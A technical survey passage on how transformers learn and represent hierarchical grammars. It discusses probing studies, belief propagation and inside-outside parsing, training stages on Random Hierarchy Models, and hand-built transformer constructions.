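Garnier-Brun and colleagues trained a four-layer network to predict masked tokens on the full hierarchy, then froze its weights and trained probes on its hidden states. Each probe took as input the 128-number hidden state at one position after one layer and predicted that leaf's ancestor at one level of the tree. The probes were two-layer networks with 64 hidden units, trained for 100 epochs on 2¹⁴ (about 16,000) labelled sequences. The researchers trained a separate probe for each combination of layer and ancestor level and used it at all 16 positions.

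After layer 1, the probes could accurately identify a leaf's parent. After layer 2, they could also identify its grandparent, and so on up to the root. At each layer, they were less accurate for ancestors above the matching level.

A probe can't reliably identify a leaf's ancestors from its hidden state unless attention has already combined information from the right tokens. A leaf's symbol alone doesn't always determine its parent, because pairs containing that symbol can belong to different parents. Identifying the grandparent with certainty requires four leaves, and identifying the root requires all 16. Accurate grandparent predictions after layer 2 therefore mean that each vector by then contains information from its whole block of four leaves, as it would with the ideal attention maps.

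Masked training doesn't require this arrangement, because the loss depends only on the prediction at the masked position.

The probes are trained on labels, so their accuracy might partly reflect what they learned from those labels rather than what the network had computed. Garnier-Brun and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that this explains the result. First, all the probes for a given ancestor level were trained on the same labelled sequences, yet their accuracy depended strongly on the layer. Second, the researchers trained probes on only the first and last positions and tested them on all 16. Leaf 1 is on the left at every branching and leaf 16 on the right, so the training data included no leaf whose path mixes left and right turns. These probes were somewhat less accurate, which the researchers attribute to the difficulty of separating symbol from position at unfamiliar positions,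 but the order of the layers was still clear.

As another control, the researchers probed the last layer of each network trained on filtered data, using sequences from the full hierarchy. In the network trained at k = 3, where strong correlations exist only between siblings, the probes recovered the parents but not the grandparents. In the network trained at k = 2, they recovered the grandparents but nothing higher. These networks had the same architecture as the original one, and their probes had the same number of labels. So a probe cannot recover all the ancestors from just any trained four-layer transformer.

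### Fewer labels after masked pre-training

If the hidden states already contain the ancestors, a network pre-trained on masked tokens should learn root classification easily. Garnier-Brun and colleagues tested this by giving pre-trained networks different numbers of labelled sequences. These networks needed significantly fewer labels to reach the best possible accuracy than networks starting from random weights did.

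This was true whether the researchers let the pre-trained weights change or kept them frozen. The frozen version is better evidence of what the hidden states contain, because only the readout could learn. Everything it needed to identify the root must already have been in the hidden states, in a form that a readout could learn to use from few examples.

Pre-training saves labels but not computation, since masked language modelling took about a hundred times as many epochs as root classification.

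### Networks that read from left to right

Most current language models predict each token from the ones before it. A causal mask blocks attention to later positions, so the vector at position 6 can depend only on tokens 1 to 6. A hidden symbol therefore generally becomes certain only at the last token beneath it, and we should look for it there. That is position 6 for the parent of tokens 5 and 6, and position 8 for the grandparent of tokens 5 to 8.

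In *How Transformers Represent Hierarchies*, Zhou, Wang and Yang (2026) trained networks of this kind on probabilistic context-free grammars, which assign a probability to each rule. According to Parley, they kept the tree's shape fixed. The networks' next-token probabilities closely matched those of the grammar. Using probes, they also found information in the hidden states that classical parsing algorithms use.

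This information emerged layer by layer, in what Zhou and colleagues call a "local-to-global mechanism". Early layers gather local patterns, and later layers combine them into a compact summary of the context for predicting the next token.

Such a summary can be compact because the last token depends on the rest of the sequence only through the symbols next to its own branch of the tree. With 32 leaves, these five symbols are token 31 and the hidden symbols above tokens 29–30, 25–28, 17–24 and 1–16.

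Zhou and colleagues also build by hand a transformer that parses binary grammars. Its number of layers is proportional to the logarithm of the sequence length, so doubling the length adds only a fixed number of layers, as expected if the network works up the tree level by level. They report that the predictions and hidden states of their trained networks closely resemble those of this hand-built one.

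In Parley, a three-layer transformer learned to predict the last of 27 tokens, generated by a tree with three levels, eight symbols per level, 16 rules per symbol and three children per symbol. To measure progress from layer to layer, Parley trained a linear probe on each layer to predict the missing token from the vector at position 26. This amounts to cutting off the later layers and fitting a new readout.

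After layer k, the probe could reach the lowest loss possible for a network that has learned k levels. A network that has learned one level, for example, can narrow the last token to about two of the eight symbols, which gives a loss of about 0.69 nats. The stages of training are marked by the same loss values, so in this network each additional layer improved the prediction about as much as each additional stage. Parley found a very different organisation in networks trained on trees of varying shape.

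### How probes can mislead

A successful probe for a symbol doesn't prove that the network has computed it. Using the Random Hierarchy Model with 32 symbols per level and 8 rules per symbol, Cagnetta and Acevedo describe two ways a probe can mislead.

Because the symbols in a tree are correlated, a linear probe can predict a symbol that the network hasn't computed. If a vector contains only token 1, a probe for the parent will still beat chance, because token 1 makes some parents more likely than others. Cagnetta and Acevedo found that wherever the network encoded a symbol's children, a linear probe recovered 11 to 23% of the variance of the parent. A rough calculation gives 1/m, or 12.5%, for a single child, which is the same factor by which each step along the tree weakens a squared correlation.

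The other problem is that a linear probe can also succeed on random layers. The vectors in Cagnetta and Acevedo's network have 768 dimensions. Because of the causal mask, the vector at position 1 can take only 32 values, and the vector at position 2 only 256, one for each legal pair. With so few points in so many dimensions, a linear probe can assign any label to any point, so it could read the parent perfectly from position 2 of an untrained network, as long as different pairs produce different vectors.

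By position 4 there are 32 × 8³ = 16,384 possible inputs, so the probe depends more on the network's computation. Even then, a layer with random weights mixes the tokens in ways that let a probe recover part of the answer.

This concern also applies to the Bocconi probes. They take vectors of 128 numbers as input and can learn nonlinear functions, and there are only 16 possible pairs of leaves. Their high accuracy for parents is therefore weak evidence by itself. The results for higher ancestors are more convincing, because probes of the same size failed to recover them from earlier layers and from networks trained on filtered data.

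A network may also hold information that it doesn't use. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval studied networks trained on sequences of balanced brackets. They could read several properties of the nesting from these networks, including its depth and which bracket had to close next. But when they intervened on the hidden states and the attention, they found that these signals had different causal roles. Similarly, reading a symbol from a vector with a probe on tree data doesn't show that later layers depend on that symbol.

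### Fitting all the symbols at once

To deal with correlated symbols, Cagnetta and Acevedo reversed the direction of the probe. They did not predict one symbol from the vector. They described the vector as a sum of contributions from all 63 symbols in the tree, 32 tokens and 31 hidden symbols:

vector = Σ_Z code_Z(value of Z) + residual.

Each symbol Z has a code of 32 vectors, one for each value the symbol can take. For each layer and position, a single ordinary least-squares regression fits all 63 codes together. The strength of a code is the share of the hidden state's total variance that the code explains.

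In this joint regression, each symbol's code captures only what the other symbols can't explain. If a vector contains only token 1, the code for token 1 explains it completely and the parent's code is exactly zero, whereas an ordinary probe would find a positive signal for the parent.

The parent can get credit in the regression even though its two children determine it, because the regression can only add a contribution from one child to a contribution from the other, and the parent depends on their combination. Similarly, no choice of numbers for the faces of two coins makes the sum 1 whenever the coins match and 0 whenever they differ.

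Cagnetta and Acevedo fitted the codes on 2¹⁸ sequences and checked them on 2¹⁶ others. The strength of an accidental code shrinks fourfold when the sample grows fourfold, so they reported only strengths that changed by less than a factor of two.

### What each layer encoded

The network had five layers, one for each level of the tree. In layer 1, the current token accounted for 87 to 100% of the variance in the hidden states at odd positions, and the parent of the pair that had just ended accounted for 89 to 99% at even positions.

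The figure for position 2 is 99%, so all eight pairs that a parent can produce lead to almost the same vector there. The network has discarded which pair occurred and kept only what matters for predicting later tokens. Cagnetta and Wyart had found that convolutional networks were similarly insensitive to synonyms when they altered the networks' inputs.

After layer 2, the hidden state at the last position of each four-token block also encoded the symbol above that block. These symbols' codes explained 98 to 99% of the variance at positions 4, 12, 20 and 28, and 70 to 79% at positions 8, 16 and 24, where larger blocks also end. For the symbol above tokens 1 to 4, the table shows the percentage of the variance that its code explains through the network.

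| Layer | Position 4 | Position 5 | Position 6 | Position 7 | Position 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 99 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 99 | 70 | 36 | 16 | 1 |
| 4 | 99 | 29 | 14 | 8 | 1 |
| 5 | 99 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 1 |

The symbol first appears in layer 2, at position 4. Layer 3 copies it to positions 5 to 7, where it helps predict the rest of the eight-token block. At position 8 the block is complete, and the symbol above all eight tokens becomes dominant, accounting for 83% of the variance in layer 3.

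The layers match the levels of the tree up to this point, but less closely above it. Layer 3 should only form the symbols above eight tokens, but it also keeps them at later positions, which should happen in layer 4. In layer 3, the symbol above tokens 1 to 8 still accounts for 71% of the variance at position 9 and 42% at position 10. Layer 3 also weakly encodes the symbol above tokens 1 to 16 before that block is complete, with 4 to 12% of the variance at positions 12 to 15.

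Layer 4 should then show this symbol clearly at position 16, but the symbol's code explains only 7.5% of the variance there. Layer 4 also begins to predict upcoming symbols. At position 28, for example, the code for the symbol above the next four tokens explains 22% of the variance.

Layer 5 mostly supports predicting the next token. At position 31, the code for the next token explains 31% of the variance, and the code for the current token explains 7%. The root never explains more than 2.2%, but it is of little use to this network because it becomes certain only with token 32, which the network has to predict and never receives as input.

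The regression also captures less of the upper layers. The residual, which is everything that is not a sum of separate contributions, is no more than about 2% in layer 1. It is 30 to 50% for most positions in layer 4 and reaches 67% in layer 5.

A symbol can explain little of the variance in the hidden states and still be easy to recover with a linear probe. At some positions in layer 3, the symbol above tokens 1 to 8 explains less than about 10% of the variance, but a probe identifies it perfectly because the symbol is encoded in its own directions. A symbol can therefore pass the Bocconi test for a layer without dominating the vectors there.

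### Symbols shared between positions

The joint regression requires the true hidden symbols, which are unknown for ordinary text. Cagnetta and Acevedo therefore looked for a quantity that reflects the same structure but can be computed from the hidden states alone, and they later applied it to language models.

They first standardise the vectors, subtracting the average vector at each position and rescaling so that the average squared length is 1. If φ_t is the standardised vector at position t in layer ℓ, the autocorrelation of the layer at lag τ is

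c_ℓ(τ) = the average of φ_(31−τ) · φ_31 over many sequences.

The reference is position 31, the last with an input token. The autocorrelation is 1 at lag 0 and 0 if the two vectors have nothing in common. It is large when both positions encode the same symbol in the same direction of the vector space.

We can predict its shape from the symbols needed at position 31 to predict token 32. An earlier position can share a symbol with position 31 only if the block beneath that symbol has already ended.

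| Symbol above tokens | Available from position | Shared with position 31 at lags |
|---|---|---|
| 29–30 | 30 | 1 |
| 25–28 | 28 | 1 to 3 |
| 17–24 | 24 | 1 to 7 |
| 1–16 | 16 | 1 to 15 |

Each time the lag passes the end of one of these ranges, the two positions share one fewer symbol, so the autocorrelation should fall in steps after lags 1, 3, 7 and 15.

The measured curves for layers 3 and 4 are approximately staircases of this kind. In layer 4, the autocorrelation falls by a factor of 7 between lags 3 and 4 and by a factor of 13 between lags 7 and 8. Symbols encoded at both positions account for 52 to 95% of the autocorrelation at lags 1 to 7, and most of the rest comes from the residual. The codes that produce these steps are fairly weak. At position 31, the three symbols in the first rows of the table account for only 17%, 4% and 1% of the variance in layer 4.

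The regression doesn't detect the symbol above tokens 1 to 16 at position 31 in layer 4, and the autocorrelation beyond lag 7 is very small. Yet the network's loss on the last token is as low as possible, which requires information from the first half of the sequence. The network must therefore use this information in a form that the regression doesn't detect. For example, the network may have already merged the information into its predictions about the second half.

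### The staircase during training

Cagnetta and Acevedo repeated the measurement at four points in training, one on each visible plateau of the loss. At stage h, the network's loss on the last token is close to the value expected if it has learned the lowest h levels and uses blocks of 2^h tokens. The network passed through stage 1 within a few hundred steps, without a visible plateau.

| Training step | Stage | Loss on the last token (nats) | Expected loss | Autocorrelation in layer 4 |
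|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 2 | 0.990 | 0.945 | only lag 1 stands out |
| 23,552 | 3 | 0.392 | 0.387 | lags 1 and 2 at their final values, lag 3 at a third of its final value |
| 93,184 | 4 | 0.202 | 0.201 | lag 3 complete; lags 4 to 7 appear, at 2 to 3.5 times their final height |
| 1,048,576 | 5 | 0.156 | 0.156 | lags 4 to 7 settle; lags 8 to 15 change from negative to positive |

The staircase grows outwards as the loss falls. Cagnetta and Acevedo write that each part of the autocorrelation emerges when the model discovers the corresponding hidden symbol, though they specify in an appendix that each plateau appears one stage after the loss shows that the network has learned its symbol. For example, the network already handles blocks of four tokens at stage 2, but the plateau for the symbol above tokens 25 to 28 appears only at stage 3.

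The researchers suggest that the network starts carrying a symbol forward when it begins to learn the symbol's parent. This makes sense for the prediction of token 32. Keeping the symbol above tokens 25 to 28 until position 31 helps with that prediction only if the network can relate the two halves of the last eight tokens, which it learns to do at stage 3. To test the suggestion, they would need to run the joint regression at the intermediate checkpoints, which they have not yet done.

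Before training, the autocorrelation was positive and about the same at every lag, at 0.013 in layer 1 and 0.066 in layer 4, so a long tail doesn't by itself indicate learned structure. The attention of an untrained network is nearly uniform, so each position receives roughly the average of all the positions up to it, and much of that average is the same for any two positions. Training replaced this uniform background with steps.

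The measurements also show that the later layers of this network were already in use before it learned the higher levels of the tree, which the attention maps had left unclear. Layers 3 and 4 developed their staircases together, starting with the shortest lags, so they carried low-level symbols first and added higher-level ones as training went on.

At stage 4, the plateau at lags 4 to 7 was present in layer 2, but by the end of training it had disappeared from that layer and remained in layer 3. Over the same period, the autocorrelation of layer 1 at lag 1 shrank steadily as the layer specialised in tokens and their parents. The lower layers therefore came to match the lower levels of the hierarchy partly through changes late in training. Cagnetta and Acevedo studied one grammar and one training run, so another network might divide the levels among its layers differently during training.

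## Training on trees of varying shape

In the probing experiments above, leaves 5 and 6 were siblings in every sequence. If the tree's shape varies, they are siblings in some sequences and belong to different branches in others, so the network must infer the grouping from the tokens themselves.

The grouping is hard to infer because neighbouring tokens can match a rule by chance. In "the complex houses soldiers and their families", the first three words look like a noun phrase, and only the rest of the sentence shows that "houses" is the verb. *Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics* (Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart, 2026) constructs a grammar with the same difficulty.

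The trees come from a Random Hierarchy Model in which a hidden symbol can expand into either two or three symbols of the next level. A fraction f of all possible pairs and triples is legal, and each legal one has a single parent. With v symbols per level, every hidden symbol therefore has fv binary rules and fv² ternary ones. For v = 8 and f = 1/4, each has 2 binary and 16 ternary rules.

Suppose both kinds of expansion are equally common. A symbol then produces a particular one of its triples, say abc, with probability 1/2 × 1/16 = 1/32. If the pair ab is also legal, its parent produces it with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, and the next branch starts with c about one time in eight, which again gives 1/32. Nobody could tell from these three tokens alone which of the two had happened.

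With three levels, the sequences have 8 to 27 tokens and the tree can take 1,872 shapes.

### The inside and outside passes

Belief propagation can't start until it knows which symbols are connected. The inside-outside algorithm, which James Baker published in 1979, considers every possible grouping at once. For each stretch of tokens from i to j and each hidden symbol z, the inside pass calculates the probability that z would produce exactly those tokens. For binary rules,

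inside_z(i, j) = Σ P(z → ab) × inside_a(i, n) × inside_b(n+1, j),

where the sum runs over all pairs ab and all points n at which the stretch could divide. Ternary rules add a similar sum with two dividing points. This is the upward message of belief propagation with an extra sum over the possible divisions. The algorithm calculates each stretch once and reuses the result in every tree that contains it, so it never has to list the trees.

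The outside pass then works down from the root. It calculates how well each candidate unit fits with the tokens outside it. If z covers tokens i to j, its left child a receives the contribution

outside_z(i, j) × P(z → ab) × inside_b(n+1, j),

and the algorithm adds up such contributions from all possible parents and siblings.

Take a small grammar with tokens a, b and c, and hidden symbols P, Q and R. Each hidden symbol produces its pair or its triple with probability 1/2:

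| Hidden symbol | Pair | Triple |
|---|---|---|
| P | a b | c a b |
| Q | b c | a b c |
| R | a c | b a a |

The root produces Q R with probability 1/2, and P P or P Q with probability 1/4 each. What is the missing last token in the sequence a b c a ?

The inside pass finds several candidate units. Tokens 1 and 2 could come from P, tokens 2 and 3 from Q, and tokens 1 to 3 also from Q. At the end of the sequence, the candidates depend on the missing token. If it is b, tokens 3 to 5 or tokens 4 and 5 could come from P. If it is c, tokens 4 and 5 could come from R. Based on the end of the sequence alone, there are two ways to finish with b and one to finish with c.

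The outside pass changes this. R over tokens 4 and 5 fits the root rule Q R, with Q over tokens 1 to 3, and gets a weight of 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. P over tokens 3 to 5 fits the root rule P P and gets 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8. P over tokens 4 and 5 gets zero because there is no root rule Q P. Q over tokens 2 and 3 also gets zero because it would leave token 1 on its own. Multiplying by the probability of the last rule, 1/2, gives c a weight of 1/8 and b a weight of 1/16. The missing token is therefore c with probability 2/3.

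The probability that the tree contains a candidate unit is the product of the unit's inside and outside values, divided by the probability of the whole sequence. Here Q covers tokens 1 to 3 with probability 2/3.

### Parsing information in trained networks

*Do Transformers Parse while Predicting the Masked Word?* proved in 2023 that the inside-outside algorithm achieves the lowest possible masked language modelling loss on data generated by a probabilistic context-free grammar. A transformer with about two layers per token can carry out the algorithm. To find out whether trained networks compute anything similar, the researchers generated 10 million sentences using a grammar from the Penn Treebank, a collection of English sentences annotated with their syntax trees. The generated sentences follow English syntax but make no sense, so a probe can't use meaning to guess the structure.

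One probe reconstructed the tree from the network's hidden states. The researchers scored its trees by F1, which combines the share of predicted groups that are right with the share of true groups found. The probe scored 74% on a 12-layer network, compared with 82% for the inside-outside algorithm with the true grammar and about 40% for the same probe on the network's input vectors. Because most groups in a tree are short, nearby words are enough to reach much of this score. A probe given only the unprocessed input vectors of three neighbouring words scored 63%.

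A second probe predicted how likely a stretch of words was to form a unit, which is the quantity that inside-outside computes. On real sentences from the treebank, its predictions correlated with the true values at 0.93 for two-word stretches and 0.77 for ten-word ones. As a control, the researchers assigned a random number to each pair of words and trained the same kind of probe to predict it from the first and last word of a stretch. The control's correlations were 0.66 for two-word stretches and 0.68 for ten-word ones. The evidence that the model encodes these probabilities is therefore fairly good for short units but weak for long ones.

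Attention in these networks also reached further in deeper layers. In sentences of about 25 words, several heads in the first layer attended less than three words away on average, while some heads in later layers attended more than 12 words away. The researchers acknowledge that the network may still use "some mechanism far from the Inside-Outside algorithm".

In *Physics of Language Models* (2023; journal version 2025), Allen-Zhu and Li studied networks that read from left to right. They designed grammars that have few symbols and many accidental matches and that generate sequences of up to 729 tokens. On the hardest of these, a linear probe on the last layer of a 12-layer network identified the hidden ancestors with 93 to 100% accuracy, depending on the level, compared with 45 to 71% for the same probe on an untrained network. At the last token of a subtree, the hidden states at that position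 and its immediate neighbours were enough to identify the symbol above it.

A network trained on masked tokens did worse near the top of the tree, scoring 78% for the level just below the root. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that a network can usually fill in a masked token from the 20 or so tokens around it without parsing the whole sequence. The hidden states of the Bocconi networks did identify the root, but those networks were given sequences of only 16 tokens.

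Allen-Zhu and Li examined attention after subtracting the average weight for each distance between tokens. The remaining weights were higher for links from the end of one subtree to the end of the subtree just before it. A parsing algorithm needs these links because, if one subtree ends at position i and the next at position j, the network can combine them at j only by retrieving what it stored at i.

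But a network can learn the grammar even when its attention pattern is fixed. Allen-Zhu and Li trained a version in which each head averages over a fixed number of previous tokens. On the hardest grammar, its predictions diverged from the exact ones by 0.0011 per token, compared with 0.0046 for the standard GPT-2 design and 0.0004 for the best version. Its hidden states revealed the ancestors just as accurately. The links between subtree ends may help, but they are not the only way to obtain this information.

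They also probed a network during training. After 2,500 steps, the probes identified a token's parent almost perfectly, its grandparent 84% of the time and its great-grandparent 57% of the time. Accuracy for the great-grandparent later rose to 94%. So the network learned the levels from the bottom up on varying trees too, but these results don't show what in the data determines the order or how long each level takes to learn.

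### Four stages of training

In a later study, published in November 2026, Parley set out to explain the stages by calculating the loss expected at each one. The study used the three-level grammar described above, with half the expansions binary and half ternary. GPT-2-style transformers with 3, 6 or 12 layers learned to predict the last token of each sequence, with 128 new sequences at every step.

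Parley measured the loss only on 27-token sequences, whose 13 expansions are all ternary. These are the hardest to learn because each symbol has eight times as many ternary rules as binary ones. They also make up only one in 8,192 training sequences. After two million steps, a network had been trained on only about 33,000 of them, out of more than 10¹⁶ possible ones. To reach a low loss on new examples, it therefore had to combine rules that it had mostly learned from trees of other shapes.

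The loss fell in stages. The table gives the step at which Parley probed each stage and the hidden symbol that had become readable by then.

| Stage | Training step | Loss on the last token | Newly readable symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 1,024 | ln(vf) + (1 − f) ln 2 | none needed |
| 1b | 16,384 | ln(vf) | above tokens 22 to 24 |
| 2 | 262,144 | best possible with the lowest two levels of rules | above tokens 19 to 21 |
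| 3 | 2,097,152 | best possible with all the rules | above tokens 1 to 9 |

**Stage 1a.** The network uses only tokens 25 and 26. Token 27 could complete a triple with both of them or a pair with token 26 alone, and on average there are vf = 2 legal ways of doing each. Tokens 25 and 26 don't determine which case applies, so the network spreads its probability over all four options. Parley calls this bigram-trigram confusion. In the test sequences, the true token always completes a triple, so it gets a probability of 1/4, or 1/2 if it also completes a legal pair, which occurs a quarter of the time. The average loss is 3/4 × ln 4 + 1/4 × ln 2 = 1.21 nats, the value given by the formula in the table.

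**Stage 1b.** The network has learned to recognise that the sequence ends in a triple, which leaves two candidates and a loss of ln 2 = 0.69 nats. A network trained only on ternary trees starts here because it never has to consider pairs. On varying trees, the network can get here by checking tokens 22 to 24. If token 27 belonged to a pair, token 25 would end the previous unit, and tokens 22 to 24 would form a legal triple only by chance. So when the last two triples are both legal, the sequence almost certainly ends in a triple. The probes support this explanation because, at this stage, they could identify the symbol above tokens 22 to 24 but not the one above tokens 19 to 21.

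Both formulas assume that vf is large. Here vf is only 2, and the number of legal completions varies between contexts, so the exact averages are higher, at about 1.3 and 0.9 nats. The drop between the two stages is still clear.

**Stage 2.** The symbol above tokens 22 to 24 helps the network find the boundaries of the last triple, but alone it gives almost no information about the triple's parent. A ternary rule one level up involves three symbols, and knowing one of them leaves nearly all eight options open for the last. Once the network also has the symbol above tokens 19 to 21, only about two options remain, and the loss drops to roughly 0.4 nats.

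To calculate the expected loss, Parley ran a restricted version of inside-outside that uses the true rules for the lowest two levels and treats every pair and triple above them as equally likely. This algorithm plays the same role as the BP_k algorithms in the Bocconi experiments.

In stage 3, the network uses the whole sequence, including the symbol above tokens 1 to 9, and the loss reaches its minimum of about 0.25 nats.

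At stages 2 and 3, the expected loss is practically the same as for a network trained on ternary trees alone. With f = 1/4, the full set of rules nearly always leaves only one possible tree, so a perfect parser would predict almost as well without knowing the shape in advance, though the network has to do more computation to find it.

The network also learned short-range correlations first on data with accidental matches. But these results come from one grammar, and Parley didn't alter the hidden symbols inside the network to test whether the network's predictions depended on them.

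### How the layers share the work

On fixed trees, a three-layer network could make the best stage-k prediction after layer k. In the 6-layer and 12-layer models trained on varying trees, however, the symbol above tokens 1 to 9 became readable only around the middle of the network. The loss of the probes that predict the missing token kept falling through the second half of the network, and it took more layers to reach its final value at stage 3 than at stage 2. Early in training, when the network used only the last few tokens, the first few layers were enough to make the prediction.

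Parley interprets the first half as an inside pass, which builds up the hidden symbols, and the second half as an outside pass, which uses them to refine the prediction. This would explain why a varying tree needs a different arrangement from a fixed one, where the network can determine the lower levels before the higher ones. When the tree varies, a pair near the end of the sequence may look valid until the network finds that no rule connects it to the beginning.

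The midpoint came at layer 3 in one model and layer 6 in the other, although both learned the same grammar. A layer in these networks therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed level of the tree. Parley found roughly the same profile when testing the 12-layer model on sequences of other lengths, so the pattern is not specific to ternary trees.

Parley shows the fixed-tree profile only for a three-layer network and the varying-tree profiles only for deeper ones, so some of the contrast between them could come from the extra layers. A six-layer network trained on fixed trees might also spread its computation across its layers.

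Parley couldn't use three layers for both because three-layer networks never reached the lowest possible loss on varying trees, even with vectors widened to 768 numbers, about 10 million training steps and various settings of the Adam optimiser. Parley conjectures that at least four layers are needed, one more than the number of levels in the tree. The failed training runs don't prove this, because a three-layer solution may exist that gradient descent doesn't find. Six layers trained better and more stably than fewer, and twelve brought no further improvement.

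### Learning the rules from local statistics

The stages show when a network can use each level, but not how it could learn the rules when the boundaries between units are unknown. For root classification, Parley and colleagues addressed this with an algorithm that learns all the rules from labelled sequences without access to the trees.

The algorithm measures how strongly the appearance of each pair of tokens, anywhere in a sequence, correlates with each root. Some pairs span two units, but if the vocabulary is large, sibling pairs correlate much more strongly with the roots. The algorithm discards the weakly correlated pairs and groups the rest into hidden symbols by their pattern of correlations across the roots, much as a learner can on a fixed tree.

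A triple abc may be correlated with the root only because it contains the genuine pair ab or bc, so the algorithm subtracts 1/v times the correlation of each of these pairs. It then compares the remainder with the patterns it found for the hidden symbols. If the remainder matches a symbol's pattern, the algorithm records the triple as a ternary rule for that symbol.

With these rules, the algorithm marks every stretch of tokens that could be a unit, then does the same one level up. Many of these units are accidental, but Parley and colleagues prove that their contribution to the correlations becomes negligible as the vocabulary grows. The algorithm can therefore continue to the top of the tree without first identifying which units are real.

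For a tree with L levels, binary expansions with probability p_2, and m_2 binary and m_3 ternary rules per symbol, the number of sequences needed is about

v × m_3 × m_2^(L−1) × (2/p_2²)^(L−1).

The ternary rules appear only once in this formula, although they may occur at every level. There are many more ternary rules than binary ones, so each is rarer and carries a weaker signal. The algorithm can learn the lowest ternary rules from parts of the data where all the expansions above them are binary. Such parts become less common as the tree gets deeper, so the last factor grows with L. If half the expansions are binary, each extra level multiplies the data requirement by 8m_2.

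Parley and colleagues then tested whether the amount of data neural networks need scales in the same way. With f = 1/4 and three levels, the formula predicts that doubling the vocabulary multiplies the data requirement by 32, and convolutional networks matched this prediction. Transformers also followed the formula, but the researchers tested them only with f = 1/v, where accidental matches are rare. The transformers needed far more data than a specially designed network with separate filters for pairs and triples.

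The networks and the algorithm need similar amounts of data, but this doesn't prove that they learn in the same way. Parley and colleagues also haven't proved that gradient descent can perform the algorithm's steps. Their grammar places every token at the same depth, unlike the recursive grammars on which Schulz and colleagues saw subgrammars develop in parallel.

Root classification needs only the inside pass, so this theory covers half of what a network must learn to predict a missing token. Parley leaves open which correlations a network uses to learn the outside pass, and whether an algorithm that works strictly from one level to the next could learn it.

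## Can the attention maps be read as an inference algorithm?

The attention maps show that the Bocconi networks combine leaves in the same order as belief propagation: siblings first, then pairs, then larger blocks. This suggests that the networks run the algorithm. But belief propagation sends messages up ℓ levels and back down, which would seem to take about 2ℓ layers, and these networks have only ℓ. Garnier-Brun and colleagues therefore designed by hand a transformer that does the whole calculation in ℓ layers.

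### Belief propagation in ℓ layers

Take a masked leaf, and call the message from its sibling s_1, the message from its parent's sibling s_2, and so on up to s_ℓ, which comes from the other half of the tree. Each message gives a q × q matrix. If the path to the masked leaf turns left at level h, the matrix is

T_h(a, b) = Σ_c M_abc × s_h(c),

and if the path turns right, b and c swap places. T_h(a, b) measures how likely a parent a is to produce the child b on the path together with the evidence on the other side. The probabilities for the masked leaf are then

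P(leaf = b) ∝ Σ_a p_0(a) × (T_ℓ × … × T_2 × T_1)(a, b).

Ordinary belief propagation evaluates this product from left to right. It multiplies p_0 by T_ℓ, then by the next matrix down, and needs to store at most q numbers at a time. But it can't start until the messages have reached the top of the tree.

The hand-built network multiplies the matrices from the right, starting with T_1 after the first layer, multiplying it by T_2 in the second, and continuing upwards. The result is the same, but the network must store a q × q table with one entry for each combination of a symbol at the current ancestor and a symbol at the leaf, because the probabilities of the ancestor's symbols aren't available yet. At the top, it weights the rows by p_0 and adds them up. The network therefore does the upward and downward passes together, but uses more memory.

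Each position stores q² numbers for the table, q for the upward message of its own ancestor, q for the message from the neighbouring subtree, and ℓ for its path from the root. With q = 4 and ℓ = 4, that is 16 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 28 numbers. The trained networks had 128 available.

In each layer, attention finds the neighbouring subtree from positions alone, using the scores described earlier, and copies the average of the messages stored there. By this stage, all positions in a subtree hold the same message, so the average equals that message. This holds even if a leaf is masked, because its position starts with a flat message and then takes part in the calculation like any other.

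The feed-forward network does the rest. It combines the two messages into a message for the next ancestor, multiplies the table by the new matrix, and clears the space for the next incoming message. To multiply two numbers, it can use the identity

xy = ((x + y)² − x² − y²) / 2

and approximate each square by a series of straight lines. By a rough count, four symbols require about 100 squares per layer, or 200 if left and right children need separate units. The 2,048 hidden units of the trained networks would allow about ten lines per square.

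The two-symbol grammar from the worked example shows the table at work. Leaf 1 is masked and the other three leaves are 1.

| | Leaf 1 is 1 | Leaf 1 is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| After layer 1, if the parent is 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| After layer 1, if the parent is 2 | 0 | 0.4 |
| After layer 2, if the root is 1 | 0.64 | 0 |
| After layer 2, if the root is 2 | 0 | 0.16 |

In layer 1, leaf 1 receives its sibling's value, which is 1. Meanwhile, positions 3 and 4 compute their parent's value, which must be 1, and leaf 1 receives this in layer 2. Root 1 produces the pair (1, 1) with probability 0.8, so the first entry becomes 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Root 2 produces (2, 1) with probability 0.4, so the second becomes 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. The two roots are equally likely, so leaf 1 is 1 with probability 0.64 / 0.80 = 0.8, as before.

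The construction proves that ℓ layers with one attention map each are enough, but Garnier-Brun and colleagues write that it "does not represent an exact explanation of the trained transformer computation". They gave each quantity its own slots in the vector to make the design easy to follow, and training doesn't require a network to do that.

### One algorithm, several possible maps

Other constructions show how loosely attention maps and algorithms are connected. *Do Transformers Parse while Predicting the Masked Word?* describes a transformer that runs the inside-outside algorithm using 2L − 1 layers for L tokens. It would need 31 layers for the 16-token sequences that the Bocconi networks process with four.

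Each layer in the first half computes the inside probabilities for stretches of one length. Each position attends only to the positions at the other ends of these stretches, a fixed distance away. The maps would show thin lines parallel to the diagonal, moving outwards from layer to layer, with no blocks. Most of the arithmetic also happens in the attention scores. The rule probabilities are part of the query and key matrices, so the score between two positions is an inside probability. In the Bocconi construction, by contrast, attention only moves messages between positions, and the feed-forward network applies the rules.

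The exact version is far too large to describe a real language model. For a grammar of English with 1,600 hidden symbols and sentences of 25 words, it would need about 50 layers, 1,600 attention heads per layer and 80,000 numbers per position. BERT has 12 layers, 12 heads per layer and 768 numbers per position. An approximate version tracks only the 20 most common phrase symbols and compresses them into 15 heads. It scores 71% on reconstructing the trees of real sentences, compared with 79% for the full algorithm, but it still needs about twice as many layers as the sentence has words.

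The construction in *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* also uses attention to group the children of each parent, one level per layer, but its calculation differs from the Bocconi one. Each feed-forward network looks up the parent in a memorised list of rules. After the last attention layer, another 5d + 7 feed-forward layers work out which words could come next, where d is the depth of the grammar. A grammar of depth 4 needs 27 of these layers. The theorem guarantees only that the network gives almost no probability to impossible words. It doesn't require the right probabilities for the possible ones, so the network doesn't have to compute belief-propagation messages.

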